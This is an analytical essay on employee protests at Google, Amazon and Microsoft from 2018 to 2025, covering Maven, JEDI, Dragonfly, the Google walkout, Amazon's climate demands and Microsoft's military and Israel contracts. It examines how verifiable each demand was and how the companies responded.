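Missile defense is a third case. The natural reading of the staff's wording forbids AI for interceptors, because an interceptor is military hardware used in war and the staff made no exception for defense. Google's test concerns injury to people, which suggests that AI for interceptors is allowed, since they are designed to destroy missiles. But Google also stated that it was "not developing AI for use in weapons", and an interceptor is a weapon by most definitions. The distinction between attack and defense may not last either, since a June 2018 blog post, *How the Pentagon Is Trying to Shame Google and Googlers*, argued that defensive projects often turn into offensive ones.

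The staff's wording is thus fairly clear about targeting and missile defense but unclear about logistics, while Google's is clear only about logistics. Google's internal reviewers, who answered to management, decided the unclear cases.

### The JEDI bid

The Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI), a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, soon tested the Principles. The Pentagon was looking for a single company to run it. The staff letter did not mention JEDI, but the *Times* inferred in April that the signers hoped to discourage larger contracts of this kind. A Pentagon official had said that JEDI was partly meant to "increase lethality and readiness".

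On 8 October 2018 Google announced that it would not bid on a Pentagon defense contract (Detrick, 2018). Fox Business' *Google pulls out of race for billion dollar Pentagon defense contract* quotes the company's two reasons. Google "couldn't be assured" that the contract would align with its AI Principles, and parts of the work required government certifications that it did not have.

The second reason may have been enough on its own. Conger and Cameron had noted in March that Amazon and Microsoft sold cloud services built to hold secret data and that Google did not. Google also said it would have offered to do portions of JEDI if the Pentagon had allowed several vendors, according to Android Central's *Google withdraws its bid for Pentagon's $10 billion cloud contract*, so it did not object to the contract as a whole. A company likely to lose a bid has an incentive to cite its principles,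 and nobody outside Google can tell how much its principles influenced the decision, though they did give it a public reason for staying out. Microsoft employees also urged their company to withdraw because they objected to their work being used to wage war, according to Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers*.

### Critics of the staff

The most prominent critic was Robert Work, who had founded Maven and left the Pentagon in 2017. At a conference on 26 June 2018, Work said that the employees had "created an enormous moral hazard for themselves", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Ex-Defense Official ‘Alarmed’ About Google Retreat From AI Plan*. Economists use "moral hazard" for risks that people take because others bear the consequences, but Work seems to have meant that employees who worry about contributing to deaths should also consider the deaths they might have prevented.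 According to The Washington Times (2018), he raised the possibility that the software might save 500 American lives. Better image analysis could stop a terrorist attack or keep American forces from hitting the wrong people.

This is a serious argument, and the staff letter doesn't address it. But Work also conceded that the analysis "might wind up with us taking a shot", as the signers had said and Google's "non-offensive" label had obscured. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Former Top Defense Official* quotes Work calling Maven a "pathfinder", chosen because it was the "absolute least objectionable thing" the Pentagon could find. If so, the employees were right to expect more objectionable projects to follow, and to care about a policy as well as a contract.

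Critics also accused Google of hypocrisy over China. Work argued that the company was indirectly helping the Chinese military through its ventures there, according to Breaking Defense's *Google Helps Chinese Military, Why Not US?* (2018). General Joe Dunford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, made a similar complaint that November. The charge applies more to management than to the signers, since Google employees also protested some of the Chinese work that year.

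Another objection was that the protest would not keep AI out of war. The Center for Public Integrity found that more than a dozen large defense firms offered to take over Maven after Google's announcement. Chris Lynch, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Digital Service, argued that the military would go ahead with "somebody who is far less capable" and that the resulting mistakes could endanger soldiers. If Lynch was right, the staff had made the technology worse without stopping it. No public evidence shows how Google's software compared with its replacement, so his claim remains untested. The signers could reply that they had asked Google to stay out of warfare and had never claimed that this would end the program. In their letter, they had already dismissed the argument that Microsoft and Amazon were taking part too.

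Organizing another such campaign within Google became harder. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told a reporter that the company afterwards shut down its internal social network and many of its mailing lists (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). News of Maven had first spread on one of those lists.

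## Project Dragonfly and the walkouts at Google and Amazon, 2018–2019

In early August 2018, two months after Google published its AI Principles, The Intercept revealed Dragonfly, a planned search app for China that would leave out whatever the Chinese government wanted hidden. Many Google employees had again learned from the press about a project they opposed. Google had run a censored search engine there from 2006 until 2010, when it withdrew over limits on free speech and attempts to hack activists' email.

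The Intercept's *Google Shut Out Privacy and Security Teams From Secret China Project* (2018) describes Dragonfly as a search app with a blacklist of thousands of words and phrases, including "human rights" and "student protest". The app would link people's searches to their phone numbers and track their location. It would depend on a Chinese partner with data centers probably in Beijing or Shanghai, where the state could easily obtain the records. Google briefed only a few hundred of its 88,000 employees on the project, and managers warned some of them that they could lose their jobs for discussing it with anyone not working on it.

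### The August and November letters

More than 1,400 employees signed a letter to management that August. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Letter 1,400 Google Workers Sent Leadership in Protest* reprints it. The signers called for a "Code Yellow", Google's internal term for an urgent problem that takes priority over other work, and made four demands:

1. An ethics review structure that includes rank-and-file employees.
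2. Ombudspeople, with staff having a meaningful say in choosing them.
3. Enough transparency for each employee to make an ethical choice about what to work on.
4. Published ethical assessments of Dragonfly, Maven and "Airgap GCP" (a plan to keep sensitive cloud data on physically separate machines), and regular reports to staff on new areas of concern.

All four demands were about process, so Google could have granted them and still launched the search engine. The signers said they were discussing the ethics of Dragonfly "elsewhere". Gizmodo's later article *Google Employees Demand Company Kill Censored Chinese Search Product* described the August letter as a polite request to shelve Dragonfly, but the letter contains no such request.

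The signers asked about process first because Google had developed Dragonfly while its AI Principles were in place, and they concluded that principles alone were not enough. Employees also cannot refuse to work on a project they do not know about.

The August letter had no deadline and no stated consequence. According to The Intercept (2018), Google had still not publicly addressed the concerns six weeks after the first report on Dragonfly. It had instead cut off staff access to documents about the project and stopped remote employees from watching company meetings on their own computers.

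On 27 November staff published a second letter, *We are Google employees. Google must drop Dragonfly* (2018). Unlike in the first letter, they demanded cancellation, a named-project condition, and they did so jointly with Amnesty International. They also asked for "transparency, clear communication, and real accountability" and for "a say in these significant decisions". They no longer asked for a review structure or ombudspeople, so the process demands were much harder to check. Google could have met the letter's only precise demand by cancelling Dragonfly, even if it then planned its next controversial product in the same secrecy.

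The November signers also used their own names in public. Ten people signed at first, and The Register's *Google internal revolt grows as search-engine Spartacuses prepare strike over China* (2018) reported 649 signers within three days, less than half the number who signed the August letter and under 1% of the company. Several hundred employees reportedly signed a memo supporting Dragonfly, which called it "well aligned with Google's mission" because people in China could not use most of Google's services. Management could therefore say that its staff were divided. The November letter was again a petition, because it stated no deadline or consequence.

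### Jack Poulson's resignation

Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist who worked on the accuracy of Google's search results, had left by then. He raised concerns with his managers in early August, decided to resign mid-month and finished on 31 August. In his resignation letter, which The Intercept published, he said he was leaving "to avoid contributing to, or profiting from, the erosion of protection for dissidents".

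Poulson also thought Dragonfly broke Google's own AI Principles, which rule out technologies whose purpose contravenes accepted principles of human rights. He objected that Chinese security agencies would have access to customer data held on the mainland, and that other governments might point to China and demand the same treatment. He had never been assigned to Dragonfly, but because he worked on searches in many languages, Google could have built his work into it without telling him.

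Some colleagues urged Poulson to wait, since Google might still drop the plan. He replied that he would have no chance of changing the decision once Google had made it, but "some chance of impact" if he resigned first. This is debatable, because a threat to resign gives a company a reason to change course that it no longer has once the employee leaves. But as one scientist among 88,000 employees, Poulson had little to bargain with, and leaving made it easier for him to talk.

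In September Poulson wrote to the Senate committee that was about to question Google's chief privacy officer. The Intercept's *Former Google Scientist Tells Senate to Act Over Company's “Unethical and Unaccountable”* (2018) reports that he confirmed details Google had refused to discuss, including that a prototype let the Chinese partner look up a person's searches by phone number. He believed about five people had resigned over Dragonfly and was surprised there weren't more.

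### The strike fund

Google's privacy and security staff review every product before launch. On 29 November 2018 The Intercept published an account by Yonatan Zunger, who had been responsible for Dragonfly's privacy review before he left Google in 2017. Zunger and three current employees said that Scott Beaumont, Google's head of operations in China, had tried to sideline the review. When senior executives met to discuss it, nobody told Zunger or the security team.

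Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer who had signed the November letter, responded on Twitter the same day. In remarks reproduced in Viewsify's *Google employees raise more than $100,000 in pledges for strike fund* (2018), she asked colleagues to think about what they would do "if the red line were crossed". She said it would be crossed if "an executive overrode a S&P launch bit", meaning the security and privacy team's entry in the launch approvals, or if members of that team "indicated that they were coerced into marking it green".

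Reporters simplified Fong-Jones's wording. Boing Boing (2018) described a call for a walkout if Dragonfly shipped without the reviewers' approval, and an article excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Some Google staff members collect money for strike fund* gave the condition as a launch without a proper privacy review. Under either version, employees would have to wait for a launch before acting. Her wording covered an override or coercion at any stage, but she had only asked people to consider their response, so it was not yet a threat to strike.

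Unlike the Maven letter, her version also relied on people who could tell whether Google had complied, because the reviewers would know if an executive had overruled or coerced them. But only six to eight people had worked on Dragonfly's privacy and security reviews, and they would have had to speak up about a project whose staff risked dismissal for talking.

The red line also did not clearly cover deception. According to the Intercept report on Poulson's letter, privacy reviewers had approved parts of Dragonfly's code after being told it involved no user data. When they looked again in August, they felt that colleagues had purposely misled them. Nobody had overruled or coerced them, so on a literal reading the red line had not been crossed.

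Fong-Jones offered to match the first $100,000 that colleagues pledged to a fund for strikers or people who resigned together. They reached that sum in about three hours, and by 3 December the total, including her share, was about $250,000. The pledges were not binding, and no money had been deposited. She wanted a nonprofit to hold the fund.

The only deadline was for Fong-Jones's own resignation, not for a strike. She had said that she would quit in February if Google did not make significant policy changes, and she now wrote that interference with the reviewers would be another sign that "resigning on Feb 1 is the right move for me".

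Nobody appears to have publicly declared that the condition for the strike had been met, and the strike never took place. Google told The Register that privacy reviews were "non-negotiable" and that Dragonfly had never reached a final one. On 3 January 2019 Fong-Jones announced her resignation anyway, citing a "lack of accountability and oversight". She judged for herself whether Google had met her own condition, and by her account it had not. She left in February.

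The fund would not have lasted long in a strike. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported median pay of about $247,000 for 2018, so the pledges would have covered one typical employee's pay for a year. Fong-Jones especially wanted to protect colleagues on H-1B visas. Money could help them with rent or a lawyer, but they would still need an employer to stay in the United States.

The idea continued after Dragonfly as the Solidarity Fund, which Fong-Jones set up with the nonprofit Coworker.org, using $100,000 from stock options she cashed in when she left Google. Vanian (2022) reports in *Big Tech workers at their breaking point are using a new arsenal* that the fund had raised about $550,000 and paid $2,500 each to 56 people, including an Amazon warehouse worker who struggled to cover rent and medical bills. A $2,500 payment matters much more to a warehouse worker than to a Google engineer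 considering a strike.

### From "exploratory" to "terminated"

In autumn 2018, Google described its work on Chinese search as "exploratory" and said it was "not close to launching". But in July the head of search, Ben Gomes, had told engineers to get Dragonfly ready to be "brought off the shelf and quickly deployed", and Google planned to launch it between January and April 2019. That schedule makes "exploratory" a poor description, though Google might point out that it still needed Beijing's approval, which the trade war had delayed.

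Google's wording changed in December. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, told Congress that "right now" there were no plans to launch Dragonfly, but did not rule out a future launch. That month Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead the project, wrote to the people working on it that "currently we have no plans to launch" and that they would move to other budgets.

The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation* (2018) traces the halt to a dispute over data. Google owned 265.com, a Chinese web directory, and engineers had used searches typed there to determine which results Dragonfly should block. The privacy team should have reviewed this but learned of it from the press. After its members confronted the executives in charge, Google barred the engineers from using the data, which two sources said had effectively ended the work.

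The letters were probably not the main cause, then, though the two sources also credited the leaks and the backlash inside and outside Google. Reviewers in an existing process did the most direct damage to Dragonfly once they knew what was going on. That supports the August signers' approach. They had asked for this kind of information and oversight before anyone demanded cancellation.

Some employees did not believe that Dragonfly was over and checked for themselves. They did not work on the project, but they could see Google's code repositories and some budget information. The Intercept (2019) reports that they found about 500 changes to Dragonfly-related code in December and more than 400 over January and February. About 100 workers were still assigned to the project's cost center.

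The code changes are weaker evidence of continued work on Dragonfly than they seem. The code had received between 150 and 500 changes a month since August 2017, so December was at the top of the normal range and the next two months, at roughly 200 each, were near the bottom. Managers had told engineers to finish their current tasks before moving on, which could account for the changes. One source thought Dragonfly was dead but wanted Google to declare censorship unacceptable. The Verge's *Google employees aren’t convinced that Dragonfly is dead* quotes Google's reply that "there's no work happening on Dragonfly".

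On 16 July 2019 Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, a Google vice president, whether the company had abandoned Project Dragonfly. "Yes, we have terminated that," Bhatia answered, according to the transcript Hawley's office published in *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing* (2019). BuzzFeed News then asked Google whether this ruled out a censored search app in the future (*A Google VP Told The US Senate The Company Has "Terminated" …*). A spokesperson repeated that there were "no plans to launch Search in China" and said that Bhatia's answer did not reflect a new development.

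Bhatia's statement carries more weight than one from the press office, because knowingly lying to Congress is a crime. But it covers only Dragonfly and would not prevent Google from starting a similar project. Colin McMillen, an engineer who had signed the November letter and quit in February, expected the company to try again in a year or two "with a different code name or approach".

Google therefore met the demand for cancellation at some point between mid-December 2018 and July 2019. Staff could verify this only in part. Anyone would have noticed a launch, and employees could see whether code was still changing, but they could not see what executives intended, and Google could withdraw the internal access they relied on. Google did much less to meet the demands for transparency and a say in decisions, since employees still had to count code changes to learn Dragonfly's status.

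### The Google walkout

On 1 November 2018, four weeks before the second Dragonfly letter, about 20,000 Google employees walked out over sexual harassment. *The New York Times* had reported that the company protected executives accused of misconduct, one of whom left with a multimillion-dollar payout. The organizers published five demands, two of which had two parts. Portside's *We’re the Organizers of the Google Walkout. Here Are Our Demands* includes part of the text of the demands.

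Google answered within a week. In *Read Google CEO's response to employee sexual harassment protests*, D'Onfro (2018) reports that the company changed several policies but would not put an employee on Alphabet's board.

| Demand | Google's response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| End forced arbitration in harassment and discrimination cases | Optional for individual sexual harassment and assault claims in November 2018; extended to employees' other disputes in February 2019 | Partly met, then met for employees |
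| Let workers bring a companion to meetings with human resources | Announced in April 2019 that employees could bring a colleague for support | Met for employees |
| Commit to ending inequality in pay and opportunity | Recommitted to its diversity goals | Partly met at most |
| Publish a report on sexual harassment at Google | Promised better reporting of complaints | Partly met |
| Create a safe, anonymous process for reporting misconduct, open to contractors too | Overhauled its reporting channels, for full-time employees | Partly met |
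| Have the chief diversity officer report directly to the chief executive | No response by May 2019 | Unanswered |
| Appoint an employee representative to the board | Declined | Refused |

The clearest success was the end of forced arbitration, which requires employees to take complaints to a private arbitrator instead of suing. ACLU attributes this change to the walkout and further pressure from staff. Whether Google fully met the demand depends on whom the demand covered. The organizers' text refers to "all current and future employees", but the Los Angeles Times (2019) summarizes the demand as including temporary workers and contractors, for whom the February change did not end forced arbitration. Quartz's *Read Google CEO Sundar Pichai’s full memo outlining updated sexual-harassment policies* notes that nearly half of Google's workforce were not full-time employees.

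Google was willing to change how it handled complaints, but not to give staff more influence over who ran the company. The board seat would have been a process condition that gave staff real power, though the other directors could still have outvoted a single member. Bit-tech (2018) reports that the organizers praised the "rapid action" but said the response did not go far enough.

The walkout was not strictly an ultimatum, because employees published their demands on the day they stopped work and Google had no chance to avoid the protest by agreeing. The organizers also set no deadline after which they would walk out again. But thousands of people had shown that they would walk out together, which made later threats easier to believe. They were also in a stronger legal position than the Dragonfly signers, because harassment at work is plainly a working condition.

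### Claims of retaliation

*Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) reported that two organizers of the walkout, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused the company of retaliation in April 2019. Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, said she could stay only if she gave up her work on AI ethics and her role at the AI Now Institute, a research center she had co-founded. Google replied that it prohibited retaliation and investigated every allegation (Fortune, 2019).

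Employees held a sit-in on 1 May. Packt's *Google employees lay down actionable demands after staging a sit-in* reports that they wanted Google to let Whittaker continue the work with full funding, let Stapleton move to another team without interference, and meet the original walkout demands. They also asked Larry Page, then Alphabet's chief executive, to step in, because he controlled the board and could make changes that others could not. Both women had left Google by the end of the summer. The public evidence does not settle whether managers were punishing them or reorganizing their teams for other reasons, but the departure of two prominent organizers within a year would discourage others either way.

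In November 2019 Google fired four engineers who had been active in workplace protests, saying they had broken its data-security rules. The engineers planned to tell the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) that the firings were illegal retaliation, according to *Google Employees Fired Amid Activism Plan Federal Labor Complaint* (Bergen and Eidelson, 2019). A year later the NLRB issued a complaint accusing Google of unlawfully firing one of the four and another employee dismissed soon afterwards.

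### Amazon's climate demands

Amazon employees attached dates and numbers to their demands. In April 2019, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice published an open letter to Jeff Bezos, then chief executive, which more than 8,000 employees signed. In September, the group announced that staff would walk out on September 20, the day of a global climate strike. Amazon announced its Climate Pledge the day before the planned walkout.

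| Staff demand | Amazon's position on 19 September 2019 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Zero emissions by 2030 | Net zero carbon by 2040; 100% renewable energy by 2030 | Partly met |
| Electric vehicles first in the communities most affected by Amazon's pollution | 100,000 electric vans by 2030, 10,000 of them as early as 2022, with no such priority | Partly met |
| No custom cloud contracts that help fossil fuel companies speed up oil and gas extraction | Bezos said Amazon would keep working with energy companies | Refused |
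| No funding for politicians and lobbyists who deny climate change | Bezos promised to look hard at the company's political donations | Not met, but not refused |

Because the condition in the first row included a date, everyone could see that Amazon's offer of 2040 was ten years later than the 2030 staff had asked for. The difference in emissions is also easy to estimate. Amazon reported a footprint of about 44 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent for 2018. If that had fallen in a straight line from the start of 2020 to zero at the start of 2030, the total over the decade would have been 220 million tons (half of 44 million times ten years). Reaching zero in 2040 instead doubles the total to 440 million.

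"Net zero" is also weaker than "zero", because a company can keep emitting if it pays for enough carbon to be removed or avoided elsewhere. Depending on how much Amazon relies on such offsets, this wording could weaken the employees' demand more than the later date does. But Amazon accepted the 2030 date for its electricity, so it is fair to say that it partly met the demand. It is harder to identify which part, if any, Google met in its answer on "warfare technology".

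The employees called the pledge a huge win but not enough, and thousands walked out the next day. Their protest probably influenced the pledge, or at least its timing. But Amazon could hardly have arranged an order for 100,000 vans in the ten days after the group announced the walkout, so the April letter is a more plausible source of pressure.

Even with numeric targets, people could disagree about whether Amazon had met them. Amazon later said it had matched all its electricity use with renewable energy in 2023, seven years early. The employee group disputed the accounting, partly because Amazon counted certificates that a company can buy without buying the power itself. Amazon's reported emissions rose from about 51 million tons in 2019 to about 68 million in 2024. The company's deadline is 2040, so it has not broken its promise, but a straight-line path to the employees' target would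 have cut emissions by almost half by 2024.

Two leaders of the group, Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, said in January 2020 that Amazon had warned them they could lose their jobs for speaking publicly about its business without permission. More than 350 colleagues then broke the same rule together by publishing criticism under their own names. That April, Amazon fired Cunningham and Costa 90 minutes after the group had invited colleagues to hear from warehouse workers. Amazon said the two had repeatedly violated internal policies.

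After the NLRB's lawyers sided with the two women, Amazon settled in September 2021, before a hearing began. It agreed to pay their lost wages and to post notices telling employees that it could not fire them for organizing. The case was about their support for warehouse workers, so it left open whether the law would have protected them for making the climate demands alone.

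## Microsoft staff and military contracts, 2018–2025

### The immigration contract, June 2018

Eighteen days after Google told staff that it would let Maven lapse, Microsoft employees sent their chief executive, Satya Nadella, a letter that reused the Maven signers' wording. The US government was then separating migrant children from their parents at the Mexican border, and the letter concerned Microsoft's $19.4 million cloud contract with the immigration agency ICE. Microsoft had announced the work in a January blog post, which drew little protest until it resurfaced on social media in June.

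Gizmodo's *Microsoft Employees Pressure Leadership to Cancel ICE Contract* reprints the letter, which ends with three requests:

1. Cancel ICE's contract for Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing platform, immediately.
2. "Draft, publicize, and enforce" a policy against working for clients who break international human rights law, which would also bind Microsoft's contractors.
3. Promise to be open about contracts with government agencies, in the United States and abroad, and to have them reviewed.

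The second request follows the Maven letter almost word for word, except in what it asks the company to give up. Google's staff had asked for a ban on a kind of technology, whereas Microsoft's staff wanted to ban customers that violate human rights law. Such a ban would cover every product, including email, so there would be no need to argue about which products count as weapons. But the signers didn't say who would decide which customers violate the law, and a strict judge might have ruled out many governments that use Microsoft's office software.

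Microsoft responded by addressing how ICE used its products, saying it was not aware of anyone using Azure to separate families. Jason Zander, the executive in charge of Azure, told staff that ICE was moving its mail, calendars, messaging and documents to the cloud, and that Microsoft's work there did not involve AI or facial recognition. Gizmodo pointed out that the January post had promoted facial recognition to the agency. Both accounts may have been accurate, since the post described what Azure could do and Zander described what ICE was doing with it, but most employees had no way to check.

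Nadella called the border policy "cruel and abusive", according to GeekWire, and said that Microsoft's technology was not helping to separate families. He kept the contract, as Bach (2018) reported in *CEO Satya Nadella Says He's Against Family Separation*. The signers had already rejected this defense in their letter. They thought Microsoft was supporting an agency that enforced an inhumane policy, even if its own software only delivered mail.

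Microsoft refused the employees' demand to cancel the contract. Just over 100 employees, about 0.1% of the workforce, had signed the demand at first, and they did not say what they would do if Microsoft refused. Two outsiders went further, with the developer Mat Marquis cancelling his own contract with Microsoft and the artist Jer Thorp withdrawing from speaking at one of its events.

Microsoft staff raised the subject of ICE again in October 2019. *Microsoft Employees Call for an End to GitHub's ICE Contract* (Bergen and Bass, 2019) describes their letter supporting the effort to make GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, drop the agency as a customer. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by the shareholder group Investor Advocates for Social Justice, cites reports that ICE tripled its reliance on Microsoft's cloud in the second half of 2025.

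### The JEDI letter, October 2018

The next letter appeared anonymously on the publishing site Medium in October 2018, days after Google withdrew from the competition for JEDI, the Pentagon cloud contract. *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*, in The Hill, reports that Medium confirmed Microsoft employees had written the letter. The employees did not say how many of them there were.

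The employees' demand was "Microsoft, don't bid on JEDI". It named a specific project, so anyone could check whether Microsoft complied. According to FedScoop's *'Don't bid on JEDI,' employees tell Microsoft*, bids were due on 12 October, the same day Medium promoted the letter to its Twitter followers. That due date gave the demand a natural deadline but left little time, and Microsoft had presumably finished its proposal by then.

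In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, the letter asked how the workers who build and maintain these services would "know whether our work is being used to aid profiling, surveillance, or killing". It also asked how Microsoft's AI principles addressed violent uses of the technology.

Engineers can less easily tell what their work is used for on a cloud platform than on a product such as Maven. An engineer who labels drone footage can guess what the labels are for, but one who makes Azure's storage faster does so for every customer at once, including hospitals, retailers and armies, and never sees what they store. Cancelling JEDI would not have helped that engineer learn what other customers were doing.

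Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, responded to staff concerns about military work on 25 October, when he and Nadella took questions at a monthly staff meeting. He published his reasoning the next day in Microsoft's *Technology and the US military* (2018). He wrote that Microsoft believed in a strong defense of the United States and wanted the people who defend it to have the country's best technology, including Microsoft's. He accepted that AI raised new ethical questions about weapons and warfare and wanted the company to help address them. The Associated Press (2018) reported that he conceded some workers were still uneasy. The Sociable's *Microsoft employees with ethical concerns of military tech use* (2018) reported that he offered to let them move to other projects.

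Smith also told Versano and Heath in an interview that Microsoft thought it would be more persuasive on government policy if it stayed engaged than if it withdrew. He pointed out that the company had repeatedly sued the government over surveillance and immigration. The lawsuits give his argument some weight because they show that Microsoft was willing to oppose a customer. But the argument would be stronger if Microsoft had named a use of its technology that would make it withdraw. A few weeks later, Smith promised the military "all the technology we create. Full stop", as quoted in MSPoweruser's *Despite employee objections, Microsoft confirm they will provide the US Military*.

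Microsoft's offer of a transfer was a real concession to individual conscience, and more explicit than anything Google's staff had received. But it did not resolve the question in the JEDI letter, because employees can only ask to leave a project if they know what it is for.

Microsoft refused the employees' demand, bid for JEDI and won the contract in October 2019. Amazon challenged the award in court, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in July 2021, having made little use of it. In December 2022 the Pentagon divided a successor worth up to $9 billion among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, so the employees' objection still applied after JEDI ended.

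### The HoloLens letter, February 2019

HoloLens is a headset that overlays computer images on the wearer's view. In November 2018 the US Army awarded Microsoft a $479 million contract to adapt it for soldiers, under the name Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS). The Army wanted one device that soldiers could use to "Fight, Rehearse, and Train", and its stated aims included "increased lethality".

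On 22 February 2019 a group calling itself Microsoft Workers 4 Good released an open letter to Nadella and Smith. BuzzFeed News' *Microsoft Employees Are Demanding The Company Cancel Its HoloLens Contract* reprints it and counted more than 50 signatures at the time, from a staff of over 130,000. The organizers reported more than 100 by the end of the first day, according to Truthdig's *Microsoft Workers Demand End to Army Contract in Powerful Letter*. They made three demands:

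1. Cancel the IVAS contract.
2. Stop developing "any and all weapons technologies", and draft a public acceptable use policy that makes this commitment clear.
3. Set up an ethics review board of outsiders, independent of the company, that could enforce the policy and "publicly validate compliance" with it.

The signers began by saying that they "refuse to create technology for warfare and oppression", but they did not say when they would stop work or what Microsoft could do to prevent it. The letter was therefore another petition.

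They also answered Smith's offer of transfers. Many engineers had worked on HoloLens before the Army contract existed, believing it would help architects design buildings or surgeons learn operations. The offer came too late for these engineers, because by the time they learned about the contract, Microsoft already had their work and could use it for the Army wherever they moved.

Like Google's "warfare technology", the term "weapons technologies" is hard to apply, because a headset does not fire anything. Citing the contract's language about lethality, the signers argued that Microsoft had licensed technology to the military before but had never "crossed the line into weapons development". Microsoft could have replied that night-vision goggles also make soldiers more lethal, yet few people call them weapons.

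The signers' third demand was for people from outside Microsoft to settle such disputes, with the power to enforce a written rule and tell the public whether the company was following it. The Maven letter and the two earlier Microsoft letters had not said who would judge compliance. Google employees had asked in August 2018 for an ethics review that included rank-and-file staff.

Suppose Microsoft had accepted only the first two demands, and a year later the Army had asked for navigation software that could also display the positions of enemy soldiers. Microsoft's managers and lawyers would have decided whether this was a weapons technology under the policy, and employees might never have heard about the request. The board proposed in the letter could have examined the software, stopped the work if it broke the policy, and published its finding either way. The signers complained that AETHER,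 Microsoft's existing AI ethics committee, was "opaque" to workers and had not prevented the IVAS contract.

BuzzFeed News summarized the board's job as evaluating future projects, which would make the board much weaker because the company could go ahead with a project regardless of the evaluation.

Microsoft would have appointed the board, and the letter did not specify who could dismiss its members or whether they would see classified contracts. The board would also have enforced a policy that Microsoft drafted. If that policy had copied Google's "principal purpose" test, even a fully independent board might have had to approve the headset. The second demand was meant to prevent this by specifying what the policy must say.

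There is also a reasonable case against such a board. The Army would hesitate to depend on equipment that a third party could withdraw, and the board's members would not answer to voters, soldiers or Microsoft's shareholders. The signers might have addressed part of this objection by limiting the board to new contracts, but they wanted the existing contract cancelled.

Nadella replied within days, at a trade fair in Barcelona. He stood by the contract and argued that the company had a duty to support the government, according to Tech.co's *Microsoft Employees Protest US Army Contract*. He told CNN that Microsoft had made a principled decision not to withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect to protect their freedoms. He said the company had been open about the decision and would keep discussing it with employees.

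Nadella's argument deserves to be taken seriously, because if a few hundred engineers at a dominant supplier could decide what equipment an elected government's army may have, they would hold a lot of power that nobody had voted to give them. The signers' best answer is that they were asking for control over their own work and that the Army could buy headsets elsewhere. But Nadella's argument works better against the first demand than the third, since Microsoft could have supplied the Army and still let outsiders check that it was following its own published rules.

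Microsoft granted none of the three demands at the time. In March 2021 the Army agreed to a production deal worth up to about $22 billion over ten years, more than 40 times the value of the contract in the letter. The headset then had problems unrelated to the protest. Soldiers in 2022 field tests complained of headaches, eyestrain and nausea, and Congress cut its funding. In February 2025 Microsoft and the defense company Anduril announced that Anduril would take over development and production, with Azure as the cloud provider.

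Microsoft stopped making the Army's headset six years after its staff asked it to. This could loosely count as partly meeting their first demand, but the program continued, Microsoft kept a share of it, and the company did not indicate that the letter had influenced its decision.

### No Azure for Apartheid, 2024–2025

The longest of the Microsoft campaigns concerned Israel. No Azure for Apartheid is a group of current and former employees who have opposed the company's sales to the Israeli military during the war in Gaza. Its core demands, listed in No Azure for Apartheid's *Microsoft*, are to:

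1. End all Azure contracts and partnerships with the Israeli military and government.
2. Disclose all ties to the Israeli state, military and technology industry, and have them independently audited.
3. Publicly call for an immediate and permanent ceasefire, as more than 1,000 employees had asked in a petition.
4. Keep employees safe and uphold free speech.

By August 2025 the group also wanted Microsoft to pay reparations to Palestinians, according to Michigan Public's *Protesters occupy Microsoft office as company reviews its work with Israel's military* (2025).

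The first demand covers every contract with a named customer, so it needs little interpretation. Selling the Israeli government even one Azure subscription would violate it. Under the second demand, auditors would have judged Microsoft against its own Global Human Rights Statement and international agreements. This is close to what the HoloLens signers had wanted, although the auditors would have had no power to enforce their findings.

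This campaign also had something like a stated consequence. The Real News describes its members as disrupting business as usual until Microsoft met their demands. Like the Polaroid boycott, the disruption had no deadline. It differed from a threat to resign because Microsoft could respond by firing the participants.

In October 2024, Microsoft fired two organizers, Abdo Mohamed and Hossam Nasr, by phone, hours after they held a lunchtime vigil at headquarters for Palestinians killed in Gaza. O'Brien (2024) reports in *Microsoft fires employees who organized vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza* that the vigil was unauthorized. This appears to be the case in which NLRB lawyers concluded in July 2026 that the law did not protect the organizers.

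Early in 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military had used AI models from Microsoft and OpenAI in a program to select bombing targets. According to Fortune (2025), more than a dozen employees then used an internal forum for raising concerns with senior leaders to ask whether Microsoft was violating its own principles. In February the company removed five employees from a meeting with Nadella for protesting. In April Ibtihal Aboussad and Vaniya Agrawal interrupted Microsoft's 50th anniversary celebration, and Fortune (2025) reports that the company dismissed Aboussad on a video call and Agrawal by email.

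In May, Microsoft fired another employee, who had interrupted a speech by Nadella. The same week, staff found that emails containing words such as "Palestine", "Gaza" or "genocide" were not getting through. Nolan (2025) reports that the company said it was reducing "politically focused emails". Microsoft has an interest in preventing mass emails to thousands of employees, and Aboussad and Agrawal had each sent one. But a filter on the word "Gaza" also makes it harder for employees to ask what the company is doing there.

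### The first review finds nothing

On 15 May 2025 the group sent management a letter with 1,515 employee signatures, according to eWeek's *Was Microsoft Tech Used to Harm People in Gaza?*. Hours later Microsoft published the results of a review it had begun in response to concerns from employees and the public.

Microsoft (2025) said that it and an unnamed outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, assessed documents and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that Israel's defense ministry had broken the company's terms of service. The company confirmed that it sold the ministry software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services such as translation. It had also given the Israeli government limited emergency help to find hostages after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

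In the statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, and that other companies supplied the ministry's government cloud. Its finding of "no evidence" therefore applied only to what it could examine. Nasr called the statement a "PR stunt", and the group asked for the full report, according to Fortune. Microsoft did not publish it.

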